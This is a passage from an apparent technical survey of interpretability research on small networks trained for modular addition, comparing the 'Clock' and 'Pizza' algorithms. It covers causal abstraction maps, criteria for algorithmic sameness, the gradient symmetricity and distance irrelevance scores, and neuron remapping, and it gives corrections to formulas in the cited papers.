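The tests against the Clock used linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require maps to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it if the maps are unrestricted. The main assumptions are that different inputs always give different activations, that each layer has activations that lead to each possible answer, and that the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's order of steps.

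This could happen with the Pizza. For n = 59 there are 1,770 unordered pairs, each with its own midpoint. We choose new coordinates (x, y) in which no two midpoints share an x or a y. Combining the x of one midpoint with the y of another then gives a point that is not itself a midpoint. The map may send this point back to any activations we like, so we choose activations for which the network gives the Clock's answer. After we have done this for all 1,770 × 1,769 combinations, the Pizza network passes every interchange test for C and D. But the map is now a table with more than three million entries, and it performs the computation that we credited to the network.

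The theorem only shows that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether they could learn such maps in practice. In one task, a network had to decide whether two yes-or-no comparisons have the same result. With linear maps, the accuracy of the best-fitting algorithms dropped sharply in the network's third layer, but with flexible non-linear maps it was nearly perfect in every layer. The flexible maps also reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights. In another task, language models had to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Flexible maps aligned a simple algorithm perfectly with untrained models, and they also aligned it with small trained models that cannot do the task.

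For one algorithm in the comparison task, however, accuracy stayed at about 50% whatever the map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their maps. The accuracy of the language-model alignment was also low when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the training sentences. For modular addition, this suggests fitting the map on some of the numbers from 0 to 58 and testing it on swaps that involve the others. Holding out random swaps would be a weaker check, because the learned maps did generalise to new examples of the same kind.

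The remaining choice is how flexible a map to allow, and Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to make it in general. The case for linear maps seems stronger in modular addition than elsewhere, because the ten directions that Nanda and colleagues deleted, with large effect, were linear. But this evidence is about particular networks and does not show that everything a network uses is stored linearly.

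### The same question about computer programs

Computer scientists debated when two programs express the same algorithm before anyone debated the question for neural networks. The logician Richard Shore had asked for a formal definition of "algorithm" that would settle it. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no such definition exists.

Their main example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The modern version repeatedly replaces the larger number by its remainder after division by the smaller, while Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. For 21 and 6, the modern version computes two remainders and Euclid's makes four subtractions, and both arrive at 3. Most mathematicians would call either one the Euclidean algorithm, yet the subtraction version is slower, and a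 child who cannot divide could still carry it out. The level of description can also determine whether the two count as the same. On a very simple computer that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two programs become identical. Similarly, the Clock and the Pizza became identical when we described both by a single variable.

Blass and colleagues give more weight to differences of purpose. Suppose one program's output is another program's input. We can compute the whole intermediate result and store it, or recompute each character whenever the second program needs it. Storing is faster, but recomputing takes less memory. These are different algorithms to someone with a strict limit on time or memory, though someone with plenty of both can treat the difference as a detail.

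They also doubt that sameness is an equivalence relation even for one person with one purpose. An equivalence relation must be transitive, meaning that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. A teacher might sort exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and merging the stacks. With stacks of one paper this is mergesort, and with a single stack it is insertion sort. Making the stacks one paper larger does not seem to change the algorithm, yet enough such changes turn mergesort into insertion sort.

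We can build a similar chain for modular addition from transformers with the attention rate α set to 1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on down to 0. It would be odd to say that any one step changes the algorithm, but the first and last transformers are the standard examples of the Clock and the Pizza.

Yanofsky (2010), in *Galois Theory of Algorithms*, replies to Blass and colleagues by abandoning the search for a single relation. He treats algorithms as a level between programs and the functions they compute. At one extreme every program is its own algorithm, and at the other all programs for the same function share one. Many notions of an algorithm lie in between, each corresponding to a rule about which programs are interchangeable. He works this out only for a restricted class of programs. His earlier paper, *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, had already called the choice "a subjective decision",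 so he and Blass and colleagues agree more than their titles suggest.

The vision scientist David Marr made a similar division for brains and machines. His computational level covers what a system computes and why, his algorithmic level covers the representation and procedure it uses, and his implementational level covers its physical parts. For our networks, these correspond roughly to the addition table, the Clock or the Pizza, and the weights. Marr's levels help explain why the two ends of the list fail, since comparing answers tests only the computational level and requiring equal weights also requires the same implementation. The Clock and the Pizza both use a circle as their representation but combine two points on it by different procedures. Marr's scheme doesn't specify how finely to divide the algorithmic level, so it leaves open whether this difference makes them two algorithms.

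### Letting the purpose decide

Blass and colleagues reject any all-purpose criterion for calling two algorithms the same, but they expect that a workable criterion can be found for a specific purpose. There are several obvious purposes for comparing algorithms for modular addition.

Averaging the weights of two networks requires their neurons to match one to one, so the strictest criterion is roughly appropriate for that purpose. Reusing an explanation of one network for another requires interventions to have the same effects in both. Checking this requires a causal test with several variables and a restricted map, and the textbook Clock and Pizza differ by this test. To predict which sums a network would get wrong after a small disturbance, it is reasonable to compare how the logits depend on a − b. By that comparison, a Pizza network with strong accompanying circles may be closer to the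 Clock than to a plain Pizza, although it never multiplies its inputs.

Choosing a criterion for the universality hypothesis is harder. The criterion must not depend on frequency or phase, since that would make the hypothesis trivially false, and an accurate network must be able to fail it, or the hypothesis would be trivially true. Several criteria meet both conditions, but only some of them count the Clock and the Pizza as the same algorithm, so it seems best to choose the criterion before looking at the networks.

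A measure of distance can remove the problem of gradual change, while choosing a purpose does not. Sun and Toneva use the word "interpretation" instead of "algorithm" to show that the comparison depends on a chosen level of detail. They call two interpretations equivalent if the same networks implement both. This is one of the ideas behind their congruity test, which compares networks without first naming an algorithm. They also call two interpretations approximately equivalent if their sets of implementations are less than a tolerance ε apart. If A is within ε of B, and B is within ε of C, then A is only guaranteed to be within 2ε of C. A long chain of small steps can therefore connect two very different algorithms without contradiction, but someone still has to decide how large ε can be.

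## Telling the algorithms apart by gradients and output scores

Hundreds of trained networks are too many to analyze by hand, so Zhong and colleagues used three numbers to classify theirs as Clocks or Pizzas. A computer can calculate all three from the embeddings, the logits and the logits' gradients, without anyone interpreting individual neurons. The procedure therefore treats two networks as running the same algorithm if their logits depend on the inputs in the same way, whatever steps produced those logits.

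1. Measure the circularity of the embeddings and set aside any network below 99.5%.
2. Measure gradient symmetricity. A score above 98% points to the Pizza.
3. Measure distance irrelevance. A score below 0.6 points to the Pizza.
4. If the two scores conflict, treat low distance irrelevance as the sign of a Pizza, and use high gradient symmetricity only to rule out the Clock.

### The three measurements

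Circularity is a score for how closely the embeddings follow sine waves. Take the four directions in which the embeddings vary most (their first four principal components), and let v_(l,j) be the position of the number j along direction l. Then

circularity = (1/4) Σ_l max_k [ 2 / (n Σ_j v_(l,j)²) · |Σ_j v_(l,j) · e^(2πijk/n)|² ].

The bracket gives the share of the variation along one direction that comes from waves of frequency k. The formula takes the largest share for each direction and averages the four, so the result is 1 if every direction is a pure wave. A network can therefore still pass with 98% on one direction if the other three are perfect. Four directions can represent only two circles, so the test does not measure any others.

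Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to the two embeddings. Let Q_abc be the logit for answer c when the inputs are a and b. Its gradient with respect to E_a is a list of how fast the logit rises as each entry of E_a increases. The score is

average over (a, b, c) of sim(∂Q_abc/∂E_a, ∂Q_abc/∂E_b),

where sim(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|) is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if the gradients always point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles on average, and −1 if they are always opposite. To save time, Zhong and colleagues averaged over 100 random triples.

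A perfect Pizza scores 1. In a perfect Clock with one frequency, the angle between the two gradients is w(a−b), so their similarity is cos(w(a−b)). On a clock face, this is 1 for equal inputs, 0 for inputs three hours apart and −1 for opposite inputs. The average over all pairs is 0.

Distance irrelevance uses only the logit of the right answer, L(a, b). Group the input pairs by their difference d = a − b, find the standard deviation of L within each group, and average over the n groups. Then divide by the standard deviation of L over all pairs:

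distance irrelevance = [ (1/n) Σ_d std(L(a, b) for a − b = d) ] / std(L(a, b) for all a, b).

In a perfect Pizza, all pairs with the same difference have the same L, so the score is 0. If L varies independently of a − b, it varies about as much within each group as it does overall, and the score is close to 1. The score is undefined for a perfect Clock, because its right-answer logit never changes and the ratio is 0/0. The score of a real Clock network therefore depends on the imperfections in its logits, and it is high if those imperfections are unrelated to a − b.

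Zhong and colleagues use two different cut-offs for this score. They give 0 to 0.4 as typical of the Pizza and 0.4 to 1 as typical of the Clock, but in their experiments they draw the boundary at 0.6. A network that scores 0.5 is a Clock by the first cut-off but on the Pizza side of the second.

### Scores of the reference networks

The first two networks in the table are the standard examples, and both have a circularity of around 99.8%. The third is a much wider transformer with learnable attention.

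| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect Pizza | 100% | 0 |
| Model A (constant attention) | 99.37% | 0.17 |
| Perfect Clock | 0% | undefined |
| Model B (learnable attention) | 33.36% | 0.85 |
| Learnable attention, width 1,024 | 99.5% | 0.156 |

(One sentence at the start of the paper's fourth section calls Model A the typical Clock and Model B the typical Pizza. This is a slip, as the scores and the rest of the paper have them the other way round.)

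Model A is close to a perfect Pizza on both measures, but Model B differs noticeably from a perfect Clock. Its gradient symmetricity is 33%. A perfect Clock's average over 100 random triples would typically be between about −7% and 7%, so the small sample cannot explain the gap. Model B's distance irrelevance of 0.85 also allows some dependence on a − b. The score is a ratio of standard deviations, so squaring it gives a ratio of variances, 0.85² ≈ 0.72. The difference between the inputs could therefore account for up to 28% of the variance in Model B's right-answer logits, compared with up to 97% in Model A's.

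An accompanying circle can change how a network is classified. Suppose a Pizza network with one frequency has enough random variation in its logits to score 0.17. If we add an accompanying circle at half strength, the right-answer logit becomes much flatter while the random variation stays the same, and the score rises to about 0.52. The network still only averages its inputs, but its score is now above one cut-off and below the other. This matters because Yip and colleagues found strong accompanying circles in constant-attention transformers they trained with weak weight decay.

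### Isolating one circle at a time

The three scores describe a whole network, which usually has several circles. To study each circle separately, Zhong and colleagues replaced the embedding table with its projection onto two principal components and left every other weight unchanged. They call this circle isolation and used it to find Model A's blind spots.

Isolating each circle also makes it possible to test the logit formulas directly. For each of Model A's three main circles, *The Clock and the Pizza* compares all 59³ logits with the Clock formula and the Pizza formula.

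| Frequency of the isolated circle | Variance explained by the Clock formula | Variance explained by the Pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 75.41% | 99.18% |
| 3 | 75.62% | 99.18% |
| 44 | 75.38% | 99.28% |

The Clock formula's 75% is roughly what we should expect from a Pizza network, because each formula explains about 81% of the variance in the other's logits. The evidence for the Pizza is its own formula's 99%. The formula for the accompanying Pizza fits the three accompanying circles nearly as well, at 97% to 98%, although by themselves those circles get only 16.7% of the sums right.

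After isolation, Model B's right-answer logits varied with a + b, which neither formula predicts. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the network adds the angles almost exactly, so all pairs with the same sum land on the same point, but the last step scores some points higher than others when the remaining circles are missing. This would also explain the high distance irrelevance. Each group of pairs with the same difference contains every possible sum once, so variation that depends only on the sum is the same in every group, which gives a distance irrelevance of 1.

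### Varying the strength of attention

Models A and B differ only in their attention rate α, which is 0 for A and 1 for B. Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers with rates in between to see where the learned algorithm changes from one to the other. In one set of runs, the transformers had one layer and a width of 128, which means 512 neurons and embeddings with 128 entries. In a second set, the width varied from 32 to 512, and in a third, the transformers had two to four layers.

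At a fixed width, networks with a low attention rate mostly scored as Pizzas and networks with a high rate as Clocks. The switch happened at a higher rate in wider networks. The researchers attribute this to wider networks having more capable linear layers, while each attention weight remains a single number at any width. The wide transformer in the table of scores fits this pattern. The researchers trained several networks of width 1,024 with ordinary attention, where the trend suggested that Pizzas might appear, and eventually found one.

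They describe the boundary as almost linear in width and attention rate. The lines in their plots are not evidence of this, because they come from logistic regression, which in its usual form draws a straight boundary whatever the data look like. The boundary's shift with width is better supported, because it would show up in the slope of the fitted line.

The change from one algorithm to the other was also gradual, which suggests that some networks may be hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. An intermediate score cannot confirm this, because a network whose circles are all halfway between the two could score the same. Isolating the circles one by one could distinguish the two cases. In one run with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded, so the same network could get a different label if training stopped sooner.

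Zhong and colleagues still found Pizzas, Clocks and the transition between them when they replaced ReLU with a smoother function (GeLU), added an equals sign to the input, or gave the two inputs separate embedding tables.

But most of the trained networks do not appear in the main plots, because they failed the circularity test. Among one-layer networks, 34.31% passed, compared with only 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% of those with two, three and four layers. When Zhong and colleagues plotted the one-layer networks without the filter, the results were noisier. The finding that Clocks and Pizzas dominate therefore applies to about a third of the one-layer networks and a small minority of the deeper ones. The procedure does not classify the rest, so it cannot show whether any two of them run the same algorithm.

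### The scores on four architectures

Zhong and colleagues also tested networks without attention. One of these, MLP-Concat, had very high distance irrelevance, like a Clock, even though it has no attention to multiply its inputs. Its isolated circles gave a pattern that was similar to the Clock's but did not match it. They left this result for future work. Adding a second hidden layer to MLP-Add gave lower distance irrelevance and more circular embeddings, making it more Pizza-like.

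Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues revisited the question with newly trained networks of four kinds, computing gradient symmetricity over all 59³ = 205,379 triples instead of a sample of 100. MLP-Add was at one extreme, with high gradient symmetricity and low distance irrelevance, and MLP-Concat was at the other. The two kinds of transformer fell between these extremes and overlapped substantially, so neither score could always distinguish them. Transformers with learnable attention covered a wide range, while those with constant attention stayed closer to MLP-Add.

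They measured the overlap with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of measurements that is 0 if both come from the same distribution. The table gives the MMD between the networks' average scores.

| Comparison | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| MLP-Add and constant attention | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| MLP-Add and learnable attention | 0.98 | 0.73 |
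| Constant and learnable attention | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Constant attention and MLP-Concat | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| Learnable attention and MLP-Concat | 1.26 | 1.11 |

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two transformers are "very close to each other under all metrics". This is reasonable for distance irrelevance, but hard to reconcile with the gradient symmetricity value of 0.77, which they label an extremely strong difference in their own table. Gradient symmetricity seems to separate the two groups well on average but can put an individual network in the wrong group, and these individual errors matter more than the average to someone who has only two networks to compare.

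The MMD figures reflect how cleanly two groups separate more than how far apart their scores are. Every MLP-Add model has a gradient symmetricity of exactly 1, so a group of models with scores clustered tightly around 0.98 would separate cleanly from them. This may be why constant attention looks further from MLP-Add than learnable attention does in the gradient symmetricity column. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues take the large distances from MLP-Add to mean that the transformers do not perform vector addition. That inference is doubtful, and it is hard to reconcile with their main finding that both transformers form the same vector-addition disc as MLP-Add.

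The overlap also contradicts the earlier work less than it may appear to. The new networks had 1,024 neurons per layer, twice as many as the standard transformers of Zhong and colleagues, who had already found that extra width favours the Pizza. They had also found a Pizza in a network with ordinary attention. The overlap is, however, a reason not to use "learnable attention" and "Clock" as synonyms.

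### Whether the scores only detect unequal phases

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose the simpler interpretation that both scores only detect whether a neuron's phases for the two inputs, φL and φR, differ. This would explain why MLP-Add, whose phases must be equal, and MLP-Concat, whose phases can differ, are at the extremes.

A short calculation supports them. By the identities behind the Pizza, the preactivation of a simple neuron is

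2 cos((w(a−b) + φL − φR)/2) · cos((w(a+b) + φL + φR)/2).

Take a large group of such neurons, all with the same phase difference δ = φL − φR but with their phases otherwise spread evenly around the circle. Let each neuron's weights to the logits form a wave that peaks at the sum of its two input peaks. After the ReLU, the group's contribution to the logit for c is proportional to

|cos((w(a−b) + δ)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

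If δ is 0 for every neuron, this is the Pizza's logit. If the network has many groups whose values of δ are spread evenly around the circle, the first factor averages to 2/π whatever a − b is, leaving the Clock's logit. The gradients also change. When all combinations of phases are equally common, no position on the circle is special, so for a given a + b − c the gradient for E_a is at a fixed angle to the point for a, and the gradient for E_b is at the same angle to the point for b. These points are an angle w(a−b) apart, so the similarity between the gradients is cos(w(a−b)), which averages to 0.

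A network of simple neurons with evenly spread phases thus has the same gradient symmetricity as a perfect Clock, and its logit for the right answer is just as constant. But it never multiplies its inputs before they reach the neurons, and each neuron works as it does in a Pizza network. This probably explains the puzzle of MLP-Concat.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* reports a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 for networks that receive two one-hot lists side by side, with n = 31. Random variation unrelated to a − b would score about 0.98. In a second test, adding the Pizza formula to the Clock formula raised the share of logit variance explained by at most 0.0012. The increase was 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits and 0.001 for noise. The paper concludes that none of its networks implements the Pizza. The results are good evidence that none has the Pizza's logits, but they do not establish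 how the networks combine their inputs, because networks with evenly spread phases would give similar results on both tests.

Unequal phases are enough to produce a Clock-like score, but they are not necessary. The Clock network that Zhong and colleagues published has first-layer preactivations that form a disc, at least at the frequency that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined, and a disc requires φL and φR to be equal. If this network is Model B, as seems likely, it scored 33.36% and 0.85 with equal phases. Learnable attention may explain this. A small change to E_a also changes the attention weights, so the logit can respond differently to E_a and E_b even if the preactivations on the 3,481 actual inputs look like a plain sum. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention as a weak non-linearity, and they found that some first-layer neurons in these transformers carry a wave in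 a + b as well as the usual separate waves, which requires some multiplication.

### Whether gradient symmetricity only reports the architecture

MLP-Add's neurons receive only the sum of the two embeddings, so the gradients with respect to each embedding are always identical. Its gradient symmetricity is therefore 1 before training, after training, and even if it memorises the table. For this network, the score depends only on the architecture and can't be used to infer what the network has learned.

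A score of 1 doesn't rule out the Clock's logits either. A deep enough MLP-Add could divide the midpoint of the two input points by its distance from the centre and then double the angle. For odd n, that distance is never zero, so this would produce the Clock's logits for every pair. The gradients would still be perfectly symmetric. Zhong and colleagues use high symmetricity to rule out the Clock, arguing that the Clock has to multiply its inputs. That is right if we define the Clock by its second step rather than by its logits.

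The constant-attention transformer's wiring allows asymmetric gradients, so Model A's score of 99.37% is a result of training. The transformer's neurons receive E_b + A(E_a + E_b), where A is a learned matrix. With 128 dimensions available, A can copy the sum into dimensions that the embeddings do not use and leave E_b unchanged. A neuron's weights could then subtract E_b from E_a + E_b to isolate E_a, which would allow any phase for each input. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that unequal phases are harder to learn in this architecture, but the architecture does not rule them out.

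The other two architectures can score high or low. MLP-Concat would score 1 if it learned the same weights for both embeddings, and the transformer of width 1,024 scored 99.5% even though its attention allowed it to multiply. The objection is therefore decisive for MLP-Add, partly right for constant attention, and wrong as a general claim about the metric. It applies less to distance irrelevance, because even in MLP-Add the architecture does not determine how the correct answer's logit varies with a − b.

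A simple control would be to score each network before training as well as after. A score that is already 1 before training, as gradient symmetricity is for MLP-Add, is not evidence about which algorithm the network learned. Comparing two networks of the same architecture is safer than comparing two of different architectures, but two MLP-Add networks would both score 1 on gradient symmetricity even if one had memorised every answer and the other had learned the Pizza algorithm.

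## Grouping neurons by frequency and remapping them

Two scores for a whole network give little information about its individual neurons, and the neurons' plots are hard to compare directly because their frequencies differ. Model A's three main clusters have frequencies 3, 15 and 17 (frequency 15 is the circle listed earlier as 44, run in the opposite direction), and Model B has a cluster at frequency 21. A wave that repeats 3 times looks very different from one that repeats 21 times, even if the two neurons have the same role. Neuron remapping removes this difference by reordering the inputs.

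### The procedure

1. Run the network on all n² input pairs and write each neuron's preactivations into an n × n table, with a for the row and b for the column. Leave out dead neurons. McCracken and colleagues drop any neuron whose largest preactivation is below 0.01.
2. Find the neuron's main frequency f with the two-dimensional Fourier transform, as before, ignoring the entry for frequency 0 in both directions, which is only the average. Because f and n − f always appear with equal strength, keep the smaller one.
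3. Put all neurons of one layer with the same f into a frequency cluster.
4. Compute the cluster's step size d.
5. Redraw each neuron's table so that position (a, b) shows the preactivation for the inputs (da, db), both taken modulo n.

The clusters are usually clear. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, one frequency explains over 96% of the variance in the preactivations of most of the 512 neurons, and over 98% of the variance in most neurons' weights to the logits. A neuron's two frequencies are almost always the same, so sorting neurons by input or by output gives nearly the same groups. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports an even cleaner result for two-layer networks that add lists of numbers, each with its own modulus. In these networks, every neuron's Fourier coefficients vanish except at a single frequency,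 and the possible frequencies appear about equally often.

The step size in McCracken and colleagues is

d = (f/g)⁻¹ mod (n/g), where g is the greatest common divisor of f and n.

If f and n share no factor, g is 1 and d is the number for which fd leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, so numbers that differ by d are neighbours on the circle of frequency f. For n = 59 and f = 15, d is 4, since 15 × 4 = 60. If a neuron of Model A with this frequency responds strongly to a, it therefore also responds strongly to a + 4 and a − 4.

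### A worked example

Let n = 7 and f = 3. Since 3 × 5 = 2 × 7 + 1, the step size is 5. The table shows one wave, h(a) = cos(2π · 3a/7). A neuron's wave in b works the same way.

| a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h(a) | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| 5a mod 7 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| h(5a) | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
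| h(3a) | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The original values jump up and down, while h(5a) falls once and rises once, as a wave of frequency 1 should. This is because replacing a with 5a turns 3a into 15a, which has the same remainder as a modulo 7.

The last row is there because it is easy to remap in the wrong direction. Definition 4.2 in the preprint by McCracken and colleagues introduces the remapped function g by g(d · x) = h(x), or equivalently g(x) = h(d⁻¹ · x). But their d is already the inverse of f, so d⁻¹ is f, and the definition gives

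g(x) = h(fx) = cos(2πf²x/n).

Under the written definition, a remapped neuron has frequency f², not 1. In the example, f² = 9, which is 2 modulo 7, so h(3a) has frequency 2. For a neuron of frequency 14 with n = 59, the definition would give frequency 19. The remapped neurons in the paper's plots have frequency 1, so the error is probably in the written definition, not the experiments.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues write the remapping as (a, b) ↦ (a · d, b · d). This is correct if (a · d, b · d) is the position in the original table from which we read the new value at (a, b). If we instead move the original value at (a, b) to a new position, that position must be (fa, fb).

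### When multiplying by d only renames the numbers

If f and n share no factor, neither do d and n. Multiplying by d modulo n then reorders the numbers 0 to n − 1, and multiplying by f undoes this. Multiplying by d also preserves addition, because da + db = d(a + b). Multiplying by f does too, so every true sum stays true if we rename each number x as fx. With n = 7 and f = 3, for example, 2 + 6 = 1 becomes 6 + 4 = 3.

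For this reason, remapping is a legitimate way to compare networks. Choosing freely among all orders of the inputs would not be, because it could make nearly any list of values look smooth while destroying the addition table. With n = 59, remapping allows only 58 multipliers, and every frequency from 1 to 29 has a step size because 59 is prime.

When f and n share a factor, the remapping can send different numbers to the same place. For example, if n = 66 and f = 10, then g = 2, and the formula gives the inverse of 5 modulo 33, which is 20. Reading the neuron at 20a modulo 66 uses only even numbers, and a and a + 33 give the same one, so the 66 numbers merge into 33 classes. The remapped wave has frequency 1 over the 33 classes, but it still repeats twice as a runs from 0 to 65.

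Merging loses no information about a pure wave of frequency 10, because the wave has the same value at a and a + 33. But the merged labels no longer match the original task, because they give the sum only modulo 33 and don't distinguish the answer 2 from the answer 35. The remapped plot also hides any part of the neuron's activity that depended on whether the input was a or a + 33. On even numbers, a wave of frequency 23 coincides with one of frequency 10, apart from its direction, so a plot that uses only even numbers cannot distinguish them.

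Reading at 53a instead of 20a avoids the merging. Because 53 has the same remainder as 20 modulo 33, it also gives a wave of frequency 2, and because 53 shares no factor with 66, 53a covers all 66 numbers. No renaming can lower the frequency to 1, because renaming preserves the greatest common divisor of the frequency and the modulus, which is 2 here. At frequency 10, the 66 numbers occupy only 33 points on the circle, two to a point, and reordering the numbers cannot separate these pairs.

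If f divides n, the formula gives d = 1 and step 5 changes nothing. With n = 66, a neuron of frequency 11 still repeats its pattern eleven times, and it has frequency 1 only when counted over six classes of eleven numbers each. These differences between frequencies also show up in cluster sizes. For n = 66, McCracken and colleagues found substantially fewer neurons in clusters of frequency 22 or 33, which have only three and two classes respectively, than in other clusters.

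### What remapping leaves unchanged

Assume again that f and n share no factor. Reading a simple neuron at (da, db) gives

N(da, db) = cos(2πa/n + φL) + cos(2πb/n + φR).

Remapping changes the neuron's frequency to 1 and leaves both phases the same. If we had called the original frequency n − f instead of f, both phases would change sign. In either case, remapping doesn't change whether the two phases are equal.

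Remapping also leaves the line a = b in place, because equal numbers stay equal and different numbers stay different. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues found in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that first-layer neurons of both the Clock and the Pizza transformer have their phases along this line, so remapping cannot explain that result.

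Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance do not change either, provided we average over all inputs. We can prove this by renaming the numbers throughout the network, so that the new network's embedding of a is the old embedding of da, and its logit for (a, b, c) is the old logit Q for (da, db, dc).

- **Gradient symmetricity.** The similarity between the two gradients at (a, b, c) in the new network is the old similarity at (da, db, dc). As (a, b, c) runs through all n³ triples, so does (da, db, dc). The average therefore contains the same terms in a different order.
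- **Distance irrelevance.** The new right-answer logit is L′(a, b) = L(da, db), because d(a + b) is the right answer to da + db. Over all pairs, L′ takes the same values as L, so the overall standard deviation is the same. The pairs with a − b = k in the new network correspond to the pairs with difference dk in the old one. The n standard deviations within groups are therefore also the same, in a different order.

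Renaming the numbers doesn't change gradient symmetricity itself, but Zhong and colleagues estimated it from 100 random triples, so their score could move slightly through sampling error if someone renamed the numbers and then drew a new sample. The circularity score is also unchanged, because renaming moves the strongest frequency in each direction of the embeddings without weakening it.

Remapping only replaces w = 2πf/n with 2π/n in the two algorithms' logit formulas, so the factor that depends on a − b is still present in the Pizza and absent from the Clock. Remapping alone therefore cannot turn a Clock into a Pizza. If a supposed Clock network looks like a Pizza network after remapping, the similarity was already there but harder to see. Remapping also preserves the shape that a cluster's preactivations form, because that shape does not depend on the order of the inputs.

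### Distances from the line a = b

Remapping changes how far a pair is from the line a = b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measure this as "torus distance", the number of single steps from (a, b) to the nearest pair of equal numbers, with wrap-around allowed. For n = 59, it ranges from 0 to 29.

Suppose two neurons have frequency 17, one with its peak at the pair (10, 17) and the other at (10, 11). In the original labels, the first peak is 7 steps from the line and the second is 1 step from it. Remapping moves a peak from (a, b) to (17a, 17b), so the first is now at (52, 53), 1 step from the line, and the second is at (52, 10), 17 steps from it. The remapped distances are the meaningful ones because each step, out of 59, corresponds to a phase difference of about 6°. The first neuron's phases therefore differ by about 6° and the second's by about 104°, although the second neuron's peak was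 closer to the line in the original labels.

A distance of 0 means the same thing before and after remapping, but we can compare nonzero distances across neurons of different frequencies only after remapping each neuron. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues do not mention remapping when they describe how they recorded each neuron's peak. If they used the original labels, their distances reliably show which neurons peak exactly on the line, but not how far the others are from it.

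They also locate each neuron by the centre of its activity. Their formula places input i at the angle 2πf⁻¹i/n, which seems to reverse the mapping in the same way as Definition 4.2. In the example with n = 7, the wave is positive at 0, 2 and 5. Multiplying these by f = 3 gives 0, 6 and 1, which are neighbours on the circle, while multiplying by f⁻¹ = 5 gives 0, 3 and 4, which are not. If the code follows the printed formula, the centre of activity is unreliable for most frequencies. A neuron that treats a and b identically would still have its centre on the line a = b, because the same mistake affects both coordinates.

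### One cluster or the whole network

The proof for the two scores renames the numbers once for the whole network, which amounts to reordering the rows of its embedding table and its list of answers. The usual plots instead give every cluster its own step size.

Take Model A's frequencies as 17, 3 and 44. If we rename the numbers for the whole network with d = 7, the step size for 17, the frequencies become

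17 × 7 = 119 → 1, 3 × 7 = 21 → 21, 44 × 7 = 308 → 13.

Only one cluster reaches frequency 1. The cluster of frequency 3 would need d = 20 and the cluster of frequency 44 would need d = 55, so no single renaming brings all three to frequency 1.

For n = 59, there are 29 distinct frequencies, and so 29 × 28 × 27 / 6 = 3,654 possible sets of three. The multipliers d and −d have the same effect on a set of frequencies, which leaves 29 different renamings. Because 29 is prime, repeatedly applying any renaming that changes the frequencies takes each frequency through all 29 before it returns. No such renaming can leave a set of three unchanged, so the sets fall into 3,654 / 29 = 126 classes of 29. If two networks each had three frequencies chosen at random, they would have a 1 in 126 chance of matching under a whole-network renaming, whereas remapping cluster by cluster would always make their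 frequencies match.

| | One d for the whole network | A separate d for each cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Phases of each neuron | unchanged | unchanged |
| The line a = b | unchanged | unchanged |
| Frequencies 17, 3, 44 | 1, 21, 13 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Ratios between frequencies | unchanged | lost |
| Lead of the right answer | 1.06 | 0.017 |

The last row assumes three Clock logits of equal strength. At frequencies 17, 3 and 44, they add up to 3 for the right answer and at most 1.94 for any wrong one, and the highest-scoring wrong answer is 20 places from the right one. If all three had frequency 1, the right answer would still win, but by only 0.017. The network's clear answers depend on its circles having different frequencies, and remapping each cluster separately hides those differences.

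The ratios also contain some information about what training favours. McCracken and colleagues trained networks without attention from 100,000 random starting points with n = 91 and found every frequency about equally often, roughly 10,000 times each. But the frequencies within a network were not independent. Networks with frequency 2 were less likely to have frequency 1 or 4, so a frequency and its double tended not to appear together. Renaming the numbers for a whole network preserves this pattern, but remapping every cluster to frequency 1 removes it.

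A main Pizza circle and its accompanying circle have such a ratio. Zhong and colleagues express it in terms of step size, the difference between numbers that are neighbours on the circle. The main circle's step size is twice the accompanying circle's, modulo n, as with d = 20 for frequency 3 and d = 10 for frequency 6. Remapping each circle separately makes both step sizes 1, which removes the factor of two that explains why one circle covers the other's blind spots.

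Cluster-by-cluster remapping is the right tool for testing whether two clusters process their inputs in the same way. It is not enough to show that two networks have the same overall solution, because it ignores the frequencies, which need a separate comparison.

### Remapped neurons from the disputed networks

McCracken and colleagues begin their argument for a single algorithm by comparing three neurons. One has frequency 14 and comes from a network without attention, and the others come from the Model A and Model B checkpoints that Zhong and colleagues published. They fix b at 5 and plot each neuron's preactivation against a, before and after remapping. The three original curves differ, but each remapped curve is a wave of frequency 1.

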